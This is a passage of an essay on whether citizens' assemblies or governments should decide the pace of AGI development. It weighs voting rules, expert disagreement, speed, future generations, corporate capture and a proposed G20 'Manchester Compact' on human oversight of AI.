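This might work for a country that depends on others for its chips. It would put much less pressure on the United States, which is home to the leading AI companies and the designers of most AI chips, or on China, which already lacks access to the best American ones. Moral authority also takes decades to build, but the assembly is supposed to set the pace of AI development now. The September proposal is more promising in this respect, because it takes less power to reassure rivals who already want to slow down than to stop rivals who don't.

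### If the public votes to build quickly

A global assembly could plausibly hear the best arguments on every side and vote to build AGI as soon as possible, since on Bostrom's analysis people now alive, particularly the old, ill and poor, have reasons to hurry. Landemore expects consultations to find more support in Africa and India than in the West for putting development first.

If the public voted to develop AGI, doing so would be as dangerous as before, but Cremer and Kemp could no longer say that the people in danger had not chosen it. To be consistent with their argument from fairness, they would have to accept the result, even though their argument that democracy limits harm depends on voters being cautious.

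However, there are democratic reasons not to let one simple majority decide. People who vote to wait can vote again later, but they may not get that chance after voting to build. Suppose the world voted every year, with a 5% chance of approving AGI each time. After 20 years, the chance of at least one approval would be 64%, even though the public firmly opposed it in a typical year. If the rule required approval two years running, and each vote were independent of the last, the chance would fall below 5%. Opinions carry over from year to year, so requiring a second vote would reduce the chance by less than this, but it would still protect against a temporary surge of enthusiasm.

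A majority may also not exist. Imagine three groups of equal size:

- The first wants AGI soon, would accept it after a long delay, and likes a permanent ban least.
- The second wants a long delay, would accept a permanent ban, and likes AGI soon least.
- The third wants a permanent ban, but would rather have AGI soon than have a world authority police AI for decades.

Two-thirds of these people prefer AGI soon to AGI after a delay, two-thirds prefer a delay to a ban, and two-thirds prefer a ban to AGI soon. If the assembly votes on two options at a time and drops the loser, any of the three can win, depending on which pair it votes on first. Equal votes are therefore not enough for democratic control if somebody else chooses the order of the votes.

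### Can an assembly do the job?

The obvious worry is that ordinary people don't understand AI. One answer is for experts to estimate how dangerous a system is and for the public to decide how much danger is acceptable. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* recommends something like this, with assemblies deciding questions of values and acceptable risk but not diagnosing technical incidents. This works well for a bridge or a vaccine, where the experts largely agree. With AGI, one expert may put the chance of extinction at 50% and another may think it negligible, so the assembly also has to decide whom to believe. But elected politicians have the same difficulty, and most have less time to spend on it than an assembly member would.

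The 2026 polls suggest that the public hardly needs persuading to worry, despite the pessimism among safety researchers that Grace criticised.

Speed is a more serious problem. Taiwan went from assembly to law in four months, but it had a willing government and a harm that people could already see on their phones. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites several signs that AI is moving faster than government, including the evaluator METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier pace. Landemore's three stages are a reasonable compromise, since they would provide a quick, imperfect result if time ran out. A pause would help more, because an assembly can take a year to decide if nobody builds AGI in the meantime. Someone would have to impose that pause before the public had approved it, but the public could end it.

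Future generations can't vote, and their interests may differ from ours. On the figures given earlier, someone who counts all future people should wait decades longer before launching superintelligence than someone who cares only about people now alive. The people who can vote are the ones who would benefit from hurrying. Many voters care about what happens after they die, which would narrow the difference in how long each group would wait, and an assembly could appoint some members to argue for people not yet born. A longtermist may still reasonably trust a cautious expert more than a majority.

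A national vote would leave out foreigners. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, yet an American decision to build AGI would put everyone at risk. Tech Policy Press' *Could a global citizens assembly rebalance the nationalist AI arms race* therefore argues for a global assembly, and notes that a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly launched in New York in September 2024 with support from Brazil, Ireland and Vanuatu, among others. None of these three countries is a leading developer of AI. The campaign group Citizens' Track on AI is also trying to bring such assemblies into international negotiations. A globally representative assembly would need members from authoritarian countries, who might not feel free to disagree with their governments. That would undermine the assembly's independence, which its credibility depends on.

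Companies could also capture an assembly. Claudia Chwalisz of DemNext argues on the Denizen podcast that lotteries remove much of the usual opportunity for capture, because members don't raise campaign money and can't stand for re-election. But lobbyists could still influence which experts speak and what the briefing papers contain. Landemore's first stage is particularly exposed, because the companies that want to build AGI would run the chatbots that ask people about it and summarise their answers. She acknowledges this conflict of interest and cites an Economist investigation, which found that the answers of 25 leading models often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of 88 countries, so their summaries might not reflect what people said. She suggests having several models check one another, but a handful of companies would still control all of them.

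In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei's plan for slowing AI. Karpf argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic is winning the race, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

### Leaving it to governments

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) to calls for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He makes five objections. Most decisions about AI don't exercise power in a way that needs democratic approval. Existing laws and institutions already govern much of what AI does. Taking part takes time and money, which can itself create injustice. The public can overlook moral problems, including harm to minorities. And participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to ask for it.

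These objections are persuasive when applied to an algorithm that sorts job applications, but weaker when applied to AGI. A company that exposes everyone to a risk of death exercises power over them, even though it is not a government, and hardly any existing law covers the decision to build AGI. Involving the public in one large decision also takes much less effort than involving it in thousands of small ones. His worry about what the public might overlook remains serious, since a majority could accept a risk whose benefits went mostly to people like themselves.

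Himmelreich would make ordinary government institutions more democratic, including the agencies that carry out the law, rather than leave AI to companies. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, the political scientist Henry Farrell also thinks that writers on AI and democracy are too attached to deliberation and lotteries. He and Hahrie Han prefer to start from publics that organise and fight over what they want. On that view, the protesters outside OpenAI's conference in September were taking part in democratic control as much as the members of an assembly would be.

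The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered a government-led alternative on 30 November 2026. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

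| | Landemore's global assembly | Burnham's Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Members of the public | Governments |
| Who is left out | Most people, by lottery | Countries outside the G20, and the public between elections |
| Main subject | How fast to go, and what AI is for | How to keep AI under human control |
| How it would take effect | Moral pressure and trust between rivals | Agreement between governments, then national laws |

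The Compact would be much easier to enforce, because its members can pass laws and inspect data centres. It is far less democratic in Landemore's sense. Some G20 governments, such as those of China and Saudi Arabia, don't face competitive elections, and citizens of the others would have no direct vote on the terms. The Compact also mostly concerns how to build advanced AI. A country could follow all four of its themes and still build AGI next year, as long as people kept control of it. However, a strict reading of "always" would rule out any system that nobody yet knows how to control.

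The two plans could work together. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone builds AGI, and governments could write that limit into law. Britain could try this without waiting for the G20. But Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.
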